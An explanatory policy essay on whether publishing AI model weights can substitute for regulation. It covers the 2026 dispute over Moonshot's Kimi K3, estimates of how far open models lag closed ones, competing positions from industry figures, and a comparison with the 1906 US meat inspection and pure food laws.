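# Can Open-Weight AI Models Reduce the Need for Regulation?

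## What open weights are and how the dispute over regulating them arose

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. The best-known AI products, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights and let others use the models only through an app or a programming interface. Some advocates of open weights argue that publishing them lets outsiders examine a model and find its faults, which is part of the work a regulator would do. Developers of closed-weight models reply that withholding the weights limits misuse and protects the investment that pays for training. The dispute escalated in Washington in July 2026, after a Chinese company announced an open-weight model nearly as good as the best American ones.

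### What the holder of the weights can do

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and passes them through a long series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the results on. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. A person who opens the file of weights sees only unlabeled numbers. Kimi K3, the Chinese model behind the 2026 dispute, has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. At one byte each, they would fill about 2.8 terabytes.

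A customer of a closed service sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, so the developer can log, screen or refuse the request, close the account, or quickly replace the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without sending any data to the developer. They can also record every intermediate number the model computes, then change some of those numbers to see which ones affect the answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, that one of its teams depends partly on this kind of access for its research.

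The holder can also modify the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. A company might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. The same technique can remove a model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and account monitoring that developers use to stop it from helping with harmful acts. The holder keeps the model permanently, so a business can be sure that no supplier will alter or retire a tool it relies on. But nobody can recall a dangerous model, as Hedlin (2026) concedes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* while arguing for more American open-weight releases.

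Hardware limits who can use these freedoms in full. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best model that fits on a single server ten points below the top of a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip 23 points below. Many users therefore rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. They are in much the same position as customers of a closed service, except that they can switch hosts and keep the same model.

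### Open weights, open-source AI and transparency about training

Journalists and officials often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects to this usage. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), it divides a model into training data, weights and code. It reserves the name "open-source AI" for models released with their weights, their training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer compiled that data. It argues that others can fully use, study, modify and share a model only when it is released this way. The table adds documentation, the developer's written account of its model.

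| Component | Closed-weight model: Claude Fable 5.2 | Open-weight model: Kimi K3 | Open-source AI: Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Published | Published |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
| Documentation | At the developer's discretion | At the developer's discretion | Must describe in detail any training data left out |

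Olmo, from the American research institute Ai2, shows what becomes possible when a developer releases more than the weights. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and tracked how the model memorised or forgot it at successive stages of training, which they could not have done with the weights alone. Few developers release this much. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data information the Open Source Initiative asks for.

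Publishing a model's weights is also different from being transparent about its training. A developer can release the weights without disclosing what went into them, or describe its data and safety tests at length without releasing the weights. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides an AI system into eight components that can each be more or less open, including computing power, the standing instructions a company gives its model, and records of how the system performs in use. The paper criticizes policymakers for ignoring these distinctions, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing. A legislator who exempts "open-source" models from a disclosure rule, on the assumption that everything is already public, may end up exempting models whose training data no outsider has seen.

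Outside inspection here means examining a model without working for its developer or needing the developer's permission. Published weights make much of this possible, but they do not include the data, the code or the developer's own test results.

### Four kinds of regulation

"Regulation" covers measures that work in different ways, and published weights might make one of them redundant without reducing the need for another. Four kinds of regulation matter in this dispute.

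Disclosure rules require a developer to publish information about, for example, training data, test results or known faults. They are usually justified by what economists call information asymmetry, which means that the seller knows more than the buyer about the quality of the product. Open weights also give the buyer information, so the case for using them in place of a rule is most obvious here.

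Pre-release testing rules require that a model be tested for dangerous abilities before its developer offers or publishes it. The United States has a voluntary version. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

Some rules go further and let an authority block a release, either explicitly or through conditions that no open-weight developer could meet. Nobel and colleagues put California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, in the second group because it would have tied safety certification to monitoring and other duties after release. A developer cannot perform those duties on copies it no longer controls. Just Security's proposal to admit models to the American market only if they pass safety tests combines testing with the power to block a release.

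Liability rules determine who pays when a model causes harm, while rules on use determine who may run it and for what purpose. Both can apply to developers, hosting companies and users. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, the options US officials considered included an executive order imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models.

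Testing, blocking and liability deal largely with external harm, meaning harm to people who neither made nor chose to use the product. The owner of a hacked bank account gains little from knowing that the hacker's model was open to inspection. Once the weights are public, a test can still warn people, but no authority can recall copies already downloaded. The rules that still have an effect are those on developers' liability, hosts and users.

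### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable American models. Moonshot had promised to release the weights at the end of the month, so the argument about the model began before anyone outside the company could download it.

Four days later, Axios reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had reportedly drafted rules against Chinese open models as early as summer 2025, and The Decoder lists sanctions and official security warnings among the other options that officials had explored since then. By the end of the week, the administration had taken a more careful position, defending open-weight models in general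 but accusing Moonshot of training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's, a practice called distillation. Axios noted in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that this distinction could allow action against Chinese companies without broad restrictions on open weights.

On Friday 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. The signatories urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and argued, among other things, that open weights let many outsiders find and repair faults. Shepard (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot. The signatories did defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and asked for targeted legal measures against its unlawful uses.

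Seventy-seven organisations, including Meta and Palantir, signed it at first, according to PPC Land. OpenAI and Google did not, but both signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. On 5 August Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) still reported 25 signatories and said Google had not signed, but Microsoft's list includes Google.

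The late signatures make it hard to describe the dispute as one between open and closed developers. OpenAI and Google earn their AI revenue mainly from closed models, although both publish some open-weight ones. Anthropic, another leading closed-weight developer, notably did not sign, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety as cover for its business interests.

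Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Monday 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He asked instead for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wanted the testing because open weights can carry a higher risk of misuse, since nobody can withdraw them.

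The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. Neither wanted to ban open-weight models, and both wanted legal action against the abuse of distillation. The signatories also favoured evaluation and adversarial testing, but they wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Anthropic wanted a compulsory test before any harm had occurred. Open-weight models were also under little direct threat. An expert at CFR, the American foreign-policy institute, said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban them as such, and that officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which happened to be open-weight.

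The government's next step went against Anthropic. On 4 August the White House told the leading AI companies how it would carry out the June order. Developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would voluntarily submit those models for testing before release. Xinhua reported that American open-weight models fell outside the scheme, though they might come under review later if their abilities jumped. Chinese open-weight models were also exempt, according to Guancha, citing Bloomberg. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that the administration backed away from its plan to restrict Chinese models after an outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive. As of mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026),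 in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends partly on what open-weight models can do. Analysts usually measure how far they trail closed models by taking an open model's score and counting the days since a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, dated 3 December and based on an index of general ability. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any model, 368. The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily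 until a better open model appears.

Earlier estimates are similar. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. For general ability, these figures hardly support the claim by Hedlin and others that the gap is narrowing. They rest on different measures and have stayed between three and about four and a half months for over a year.

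The evidence on hacking is more detailed. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding flaws in a website. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models of February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model must break into step by step without help. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from November 2025 on one of these networks, which involves a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

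AISI ran these tests before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later examined the model together. On a test built from real flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, was six to seven months behind. That is at the top of AISI's range, but Epoch AI used different tests, so the two figures cannot show whether the gap has widened since July.

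All these lags measure the age of the closed models that open ones have now matched. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The lag also affects marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. When an open-weight model matches a closed one from six months before, the release lets people use an existing ability without the developer's monitoring and at a lower price. One long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

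## The argument that public inspection can replace rules

Most public defences of open weights concern the freedom to publish a model. Many also contain a more ambitious claim, that a government has less reason to supervise a model once anyone can examine it. Advocates usually make this argument in pieces, alongside points about cost, competition and China. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

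1. Governments regulate a product because outsiders cannot see what it does.
2. Published weights let outsiders see what a model does.
3. Many independent examiners find faults that the developer missed or hid.
4. Once people know about a fault, someone repairs it, customers avoid the model, or courts punish the resulting harm under ordinary law.
5. A government gatekeeper therefore adds little.

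The opening premise is partly a historical claim about why governments regulate, which can be tested against the record of food safety, and partly an opinion about when they should. It is incomplete as a general account, because governments control who may buy dynamite even though its effects are well known.

The other three premises are empirical. Published weights let outsiders study a model, but how much they can learn depends on how good their methods are.

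The idea that many examiners find more faults comes from open-source software. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, a June 2026 op-ed by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and Xu, quotes the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Its examples are researchers who train unwanted behaviour such as censorship out of a model, and engineers who fix bugs in the software that runs it. An engineer fixes that software by finding the faulty line and rewriting it. Weights have no such lines, so the success of open-source software is only indirect evidence about them. Better evidence would be a record of faults that outsiders found in published weights and could not have found through the developer's own service.

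The premise about known faults combines separate claims about repair, customers and courts. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) describes how repair works for Drupal, the open-source publishing software Buytaert founded. Drupal's security team keeps a reported vulnerability private while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. This works because site owners want the upgrade. A company that relies on an open-weight model would probably want a safer version too, but a criminal would keep the old one. Courts can punish the criminal afterwards if the police find them, but that is inadequate when the harm is very large.

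Even if all four premises held, they would show only that public inspection can replace rules meant to uncover faults. The argument would not cover rules with other purposes, such as establishing who pays for damage or delaying a release while hospitals secure their computers.

### Howard's and Zuckerberg's essays, and what followed

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly a licence to develop or offer them. He reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insisted on a guarantee would therefore have to keep the model away from the public and allow only a restricted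 service. The few people with full access would then have an enormous advantage, and others would try to match it by stealing the model or training their own. Howard thought society would be safer if everyone had access and experts in many fields could look for threats and counter them.

He supported some regulation, including rules for high-risk uses and liability for people who cause harm. He also suggested that the law could require developers to disclose how they built their models and datasets, a disclosure he compared to nutrition labels. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to say so, and in some cases pass safety checks first.

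Howard's distinction between developing a model and using it leaves out publication, the step in between. He argued that development harms nobody, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That is reasonable for a model kept on its developer's computers. But publishing the weights lets anyone use the model, and rules on use are hard to enforce against people running private copies. This omission mattered less in 2023, when by Howard's account the best open models matched only second-tier commercial ones. Open models now trail the best closed ones by a few months.

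Howard has largely kept to his position. In April 2024 he wrote that if the law made the creators of general-purpose tools liable, only big businesses could afford to create them (quoted in Willison, 2024). His company, Answer.AI, has released an open-source system for training a large language model at home. In June 2026 he accused Anthropic of using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, and added that he would rather "democratize" AI's self-improvement than slow it down (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

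Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published his essay in July 2024 alongside new models in Meta's open-weight Llama family. According to Time, he distinguished accidental harm from deliberate misuse. On accidents, he argued that transparent systems are easier to scrutinise and improve, as open-source software had shown. On misuse, he argued that governments and large companies, having more computing power, could use their own AI to police people with less. This second argument depends on defenders staying ahead of attackers, not on public inspection. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI objected that a virus can kill in days while a treatment can take years to deploy.

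Meta has since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but did not release the weights, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August, Zuckerberg promised in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* to resume some open releases, and a small model, Muse Glimmer, came out the same day. On 15 October Meta released the weights of a much larger model under a licence with "limited commercial terms", according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

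Meta's most advanced model, Muse Wonder, remains closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Alexandr Wang, a senior Meta executive, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. This decision and Meta's return to open releases are both compatible with real concern about misuse and with commercial interest. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'.

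### How much regulation openness might replace

Advocates disagree about how much regulation openness can replace. Some think it can replace all regulation of models. Others would regulate how models are used instead of the models themselves, or would exempt open models from particular duties.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, came close to the most ambitious view in a 2026 speech at the United Nations (transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, Belshaw, 2026). He compared limiting access to AI on security grounds with limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". His reason was that people have greatly overstated the dangers. He said little about how inspection would reduce the dangers if they are greater than he believes.

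Lambert and Xu rely more on inspection. They describe open source as the "sunlight" that disinfects, although they also think the security implications of open models that approach the frontier are worth monitoring. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, put the point more bluntly in its 2024 article *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*, writing that "there is nothing dangerous about transparency". But publishing weights gives people a working tool as well as information.

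Buytaert makes a more careful case for Howard's view that governments should regulate uses and leave models alone. He would make each party responsible for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and the decision to release, hosting sites for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what a model can access, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with the rules on cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

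Buytaert would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed that threshold, though he thought one eventually would. A government can hardly have clear evidence about an unreleased model unless someone has tested it. His standard therefore depends on a rule requiring tests, or at least on developers who test thoroughly and share the results.

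In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg also leaves a role for government. He wants tighter control over the physical production of harmful materials, and proposes that leading developers give officials early versions of their models during training so that the government can secure critical systems before release. He expects billions of people to scrutinise the AI agents they use, but they could do that through a closed service, so this kind of scrutiny is not a reason to publish weights.

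The most modest claim is that open models should be exempt from some duties. The European Union's AI Act already exempts open-source models from certain documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risks, as Kitson notes, and the White House testing scheme of August 2026 left out American open-weight models. Amodei also favours exemptions, but he would base them on a model's abilities, whether its weights are open or closed. Exempting open models makes most sense where publishing them already provides what a rule requires, which is not the case for rules on disclosing training data.

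### The reasoning of the July 2026 letter

Most of the industry letter of July 2026, as hosted by Microsoft, is about economics. The signatories argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among cloud and chip companies as well as developers, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. The letter never suggests that regulators should withdraw because the public can inspect models.

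The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control at release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They gave two reasons for publishing anyway. The first was that outsiders can examine open models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The second was that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use.

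Inspection and the needs of defenders support different policies. Inspection is a reason to give researchers access to a model, which a developer might arrange without publishing the weights. The needs of defenders are a reason to make capable models widely available, which could be right even if nobody found a fault in one. In its reply, Anthropic accepted much of the economic case but did not accept that either of these claims holds in general. Amodei thought it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders, and he wanted to settle the question by testing models before release.

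The signatories also asked policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. This is sensible if outside inspection is to do some of a regulator's work, because that inspection needs funding.

The signatories' request for protections tied to demonstrated harms is harder to assess, because they did not say what counts as a demonstration. If only a real attack counts, the protections would come after the weights have spread, but if a laboratory test counts, the signatories and Amodei want much the same thing. In a July 2024 finding that R Street Institute quoted, the US Commerce Department said it had too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting weights, and too little to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate.

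In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models. Willison thought the worry about such limits was reasonable after the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, a closed model, in June (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

### Regulatory capture and concentrated control

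Many advocates also argue that regulation favours large companies, which can afford to comply, and that closed models leave a handful of those companies in control of an important technology. This can be true whether or not outsiders are good at finding faults.

Regulatory capture means that a dominant company or industry shapes the rules to protect itself instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that cheap generics never reach the market. David Sacks accuses Amodei of attempting this by using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. In August 2026, Sacks said that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval, and that the United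 States would be at a disadvantage to China, which would not accept the same constraints.

Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture in a post on 15 August. He argued that regulating AI and distributing it widely can be compatible, because the effect of regulation depends on what it requires. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. His main example was S.B. 53, California's law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported and which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He says Anthropic objected to the lower threshold in S.B. 1047. He also favours stricter tests for models at the frontier than for those behind it, which would help challengers, including open-weight developers.

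Exemptions like these spare a startup below the threshold the cost of a compliance department. They do less for a large open-weight developer that must monitor its model after release, as in S.B. 1047. A rule can therefore exempt small companies and still favour closed models. Sacks's charge is weakest against a test that applies equally to open and closed models of similar ability, provided that an open-weight developer can pass it.

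Kahn accepts that large companies probably find compliance easier, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules. Restaurants are an easy case, because opening one costs far less than training a frontier model, but they show that regulation and competition can coexist where the cost of entry is low.

Closed models raise concerns about influence as well as prices. In the speech that Belshaw transcribed, LeCun warned that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants, and that a few companies in the United States and China could end up shaping the culture and politics of everyone else. Open weights help because other countries and organisations can adapt a model to their own languages and values. Amodei objects that AI tends to concentrate power anyway because of the computing it requires, and that open weights merely shift some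 of that power to whoever owns the most chips. Openness also doesn't help much if everyone depends on the same supplier. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

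### Gold's proposal to make publication a legal duty

Jake Gold, a software engineer in San Francisco, has proposed a law based on the argument about capture. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) replies to a 12 September essay in which Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Gold would instead require any company that offers an AI model to the public to publish the model's weights. Under this law, Anthropic would have had to release Fable's weights on the day it launched the model. Internal and research models would be exempt, and governments could still get access to unreleased ones.

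Gold argues that the leading developers will help write any rule other than his, because nobody else understands the technical details, and that these rules will accumulate until only big companies can keep up. He also says that his proposed law would slow progress at the frontier, presumably because a company that must give away each model has less reason to spend heavily on the next. Neither reason depends on outsiders finding faults.

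The proposal is itself a demanding regulation. It would replace duties to test and report with a duty to publish. Some authority would have to decide when a company is offering a model to the public, such as whether a contract with fifty banks counts, and check that the published weights are the ones the company actually runs. Gold writes that "There's nothing in it to game or dodge", but the proposal exempts internal models, so a company could keep its best model for its own staff and sell what they make with it.

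Other advocates of openness would regard that as the worst result. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that "the most dangerous scenario" was for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In 2023, Howard mainly feared that insiders would have full access while everyone else had less. Gold's law would also stop companies from offering models with dangerous abilities through services they monitor, as they can now. They would have to give the weights to everyone or keep the model from the public entirely. A government could test models first and exempt the dangerous ones from publication, but it would then be the gatekeeper that Gold wants to avoid.

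## What meat inspection shows about information and rules

Meatpacking is a good test of the idea that governments regulate products because outsiders cannot see their faults. In 1906 Americans learned how Chicago's packing houses handled their food, and within months Congress passed two laws. One sent government inspectors into the plants, while the other relied on honest labels and on prosecuting sellers after violations.

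### The Chicago packing houses

In 1906, Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel set in Chicago's meatpacking plants. He wanted to win readers over to socialism, but they were outraged by the filth in their food. President Theodore Roosevelt first had the Bureau of Animal Industry investigate. The bureau ran the existing meat inspection, so it was partly investigating itself, and Roosevelt soon sent two outsiders as well: Charles Neill, the federal Commissioner of Labor, and James Reynolds, whom the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Pure Food and Drug Act* describes as a social worker and reformer.

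For *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*, Reynolds and Neill (1906) spent two and a half weeks in Chicago. They rejected most of the affidavits people offered them and reported only what they had seen themselves. They described workers shovelling meat off dirty wooden floors and handling sausage meat after using toilets that had no washbasins. One table held several hundred pounds of cooked scraps mixed with pigskin and bits of rope, which the man in charge said would go into "potted ham". A freshly cleaned hog fell from its rail and slid partway into a men's privy, and two workers hung it up with the other carcasses without washing it.

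All this happened in plants that the government already inspected. Under an 1891 law, federal inspectors checked carcasses after slaughter, and Reynolds and Neill thought they did so conscientiously. But the inspectors had no authority over what happened to the meat afterwards. Packers still labelled their cans as containing inspected meat, and added the words "Quality guaranteed". In two plants, workers were washing the labels off old cans and heating the contents to "liven up" the meat before relabelling it, again with the government's name. One batch was more than two years old. Buyers had information about the meat, but it misled them because it made a careful check at one stage look like assurance about every later stage.

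Foreign customers generally got better meat from the same industry. The law barred exports of uninspected meat but let packers sell it across state lines at home. Inspectors used microscopes to check pork bound for Germany for the parasite that causes trichinosis, but they did not check pork sold to Americans this way. Neither German nor American shoppers could see the parasite, so the rules are the most likely explanation for the difference. The protection had limits, though. Reynolds and Neill watched a worker in dirty trousers kneel among the best sausage meat, which was going abroad to be eaten uncooked.

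Publicity also had some effect by itself. In June 1906, Roosevelt wrote in *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to James Wolcott Wadsworth* that the investigations alone had improved the plants. He still wanted much wider powers of inspection. In the message accompanying the investigators' report, he told Congress that without a law, the improvement would last only as long as people remembered it.

### The two laws of 1906

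The Meat Inspection Act placed inspectors, appointed by the Secretary of Agriculture, at several points in meat production. Congress re-enacted its rules the following March in *An Act Making appropriations for the Department of Agriculture* (1907). Inspectors could examine live animals on arrival, and the plant had to slaughter any sick-looking ones separately. After slaughter, an inspector had to examine each carcass and mark it "Inspected and passed" or "Inspected and condemned". The plant had to make condemned meat unusable as food while an inspector watched. Inspectors could check the meat again later, and they also inspected products that customers returned.

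The Act also covered sausages, canned goods and other prepared foods, which the 1891 system had missed. It let inspectors enter every part of a plant "at all times, by day or night", a passage the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Pittsburgh Melting Co. v. Totten* (1918). If a plant failed to destroy condemned meat, the Secretary could withdraw its inspectors, a severe penalty because the Act barred uninspected meat from interstate trade. *Post mortem examination of carcasses and marking or labeling*, a section of today's federal code, still requires inspectors to examine carcasses after slaughter.

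Roosevelt wanted packers to pay for inspection through a fee on each animal, which he said would never exceed eight cents. He feared that Congress would otherwise underfund the inspectors once the public lost interest. Congress instead set aside $3 million a year from the Treasury.

Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drug Act on the same day, but it worked differently. Under the *Pure food act* (1906), government chemists examined samples of food and medicine. If a sample failed, the seller got a hearing, and the Department of Agriculture then referred any violation to a federal prosecutor. A court could order the goods seized and destroyed, but a first offence in interstate trade carried a fine of at most $200.

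The Act regulated labels and also banned food with harmful additives or rotten ingredients. But it did not place inspectors in factories or require products to be approved before sale. Buyers relied on the label, which could not contain false statements and had to declare certain drugs, such as morphine and cocaine. Sellers did not have to list every ingredient, and makers of wholesome proprietary foods could keep their formulas secret.

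Requiring truthful labels left large gaps in consumer protection. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not prohibit false claims about what a medicine could cure, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a law review note. Sellers could keep promoting quack remedies for cancer as long as they described the contents accurately. Then in 1937 more than 100 people, many of them children, died after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* recounts that the maker had tested the product's appearance, fragrance and flavour but not its safety. A rule requiring the company to publish its test results would have revealed no danger, because the company had not tested for any. The next year Congress required companies to prove that drugs were safe before selling them.

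### Whether the big packers gained

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the meat law ultimately favoured the large packers because it standardised production costs across the industry, and smaller competitors that could not afford them left the market. Lindsey largely accepts this account, relying on an unpublished 2018 manuscript by Patrick Newman. In that version, the big packers opposed federal inspection until Sinclair's book damaged trust in their products. They then supported it to win customers back, provided that taxpayers paid for it.

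The taxpayer funding is weak evidence that the law favoured big companies. Roosevelt's fee would have charged each packer in proportion to the animals it killed, so dropping it helped small firms too. The cost of rebuilding is better evidence, because new drains, washable walls and washrooms cost a large plant less per animal than a small one. A few small packers also lost an advantage. Reynolds and Neill had found that these packers had no inspectors and could sell their meat anywhere in the country.

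Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, examined why Congress passed the companion law, the Pure Food and Drug Act. They found that some producers wanted to handicap their rivals and that reformers wanted more reliable products, while crusading journalists and their allies in government influenced the timing. But the groups that pushed for the Act did not end up benefiting, because they could not control the agency or the courts that enforced it. This shows that a company's support for a law is a poor guide to whether the company will gain from it, though it does not refute Kolko on meat.

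A packer could also have an honest reason to want inspection. When buyers cannot tell clean meat from dirty, a company with a clean plant earns nothing extra for it until somebody credible vouches for the product. Both motives could apply to Anthropic's support for compulsory testing of AI models. Knowing which is stronger would not settle whether the tests are a good idea.

### How writers on AI use the comparison

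Forum AI makes the most direct comparison between AI and meatpacking. It argues that shoppers could not judge meat through a sealed can, just as users cannot judge a model whose bias may appear only after dozens of conversations. It wants independent bodies to certify models against published standards, and thinks private organisations are better placed to do this than government. Forum AI evaluates models for political bias, so it has a business interest in this proposal.

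The history supports a stronger remedy than the one Forum AI proposes. The inspectors of 1906 could inspect plants without the packers' consent and condemn meat. A private certifier has neither power unless a law grants it. Forum AI also writes that Roosevelt's investigators "confirmed everything", but the investigators, Reynolds and Neill, told him they were not ready to report on the alleged use of chemicals and dyes.

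*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) draws on the same period to argue that AI needs well-funded testing institutions. It cites Harvey Wiley, a government chemist who gave suspect food additives to volunteers known as the "Poison Squad" to see what harm the additives did. His experiments also show why access to a product may not be enough. Anyone could buy food containing these additives, but learning what they did took a laboratory, willing subjects and years of work.

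Lindsey treats both 1906 laws as warnings about weak regulation. He compares the Pure Food and Drug Act's focus on ingredients with California's vetoed bill S.B. 1047, which would have covered models according to the cost and amount of computing used to train them. Neither ingredients nor training inputs show what the finished product does. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, was trained with about 3% of the computing specified in the bill's threshold, yet it outscored leading models from a few months earlier on one test of ability. Lindsey also worries that industry members on the bill's proposed oversight board would have weakened oversight, as the packers influenced meat inspection. Lindsey recommends a central regulator with technical expertise, so the note does not support leaving the job to the public.

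Kahn, who used San Francisco's restaurants to argue that regulation and competition can coexist, also repeats a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who often says that a sandwich shop in the city has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn notes that California's frontier AI law has made this less true. The quip is a fair complaint about how few rules AI companies face, but it does not help anyone decide which rules they should face. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that deference to the food industry led to a public health crisis, and that politicians who protect the technology industry at all costs are repeating the mistake.

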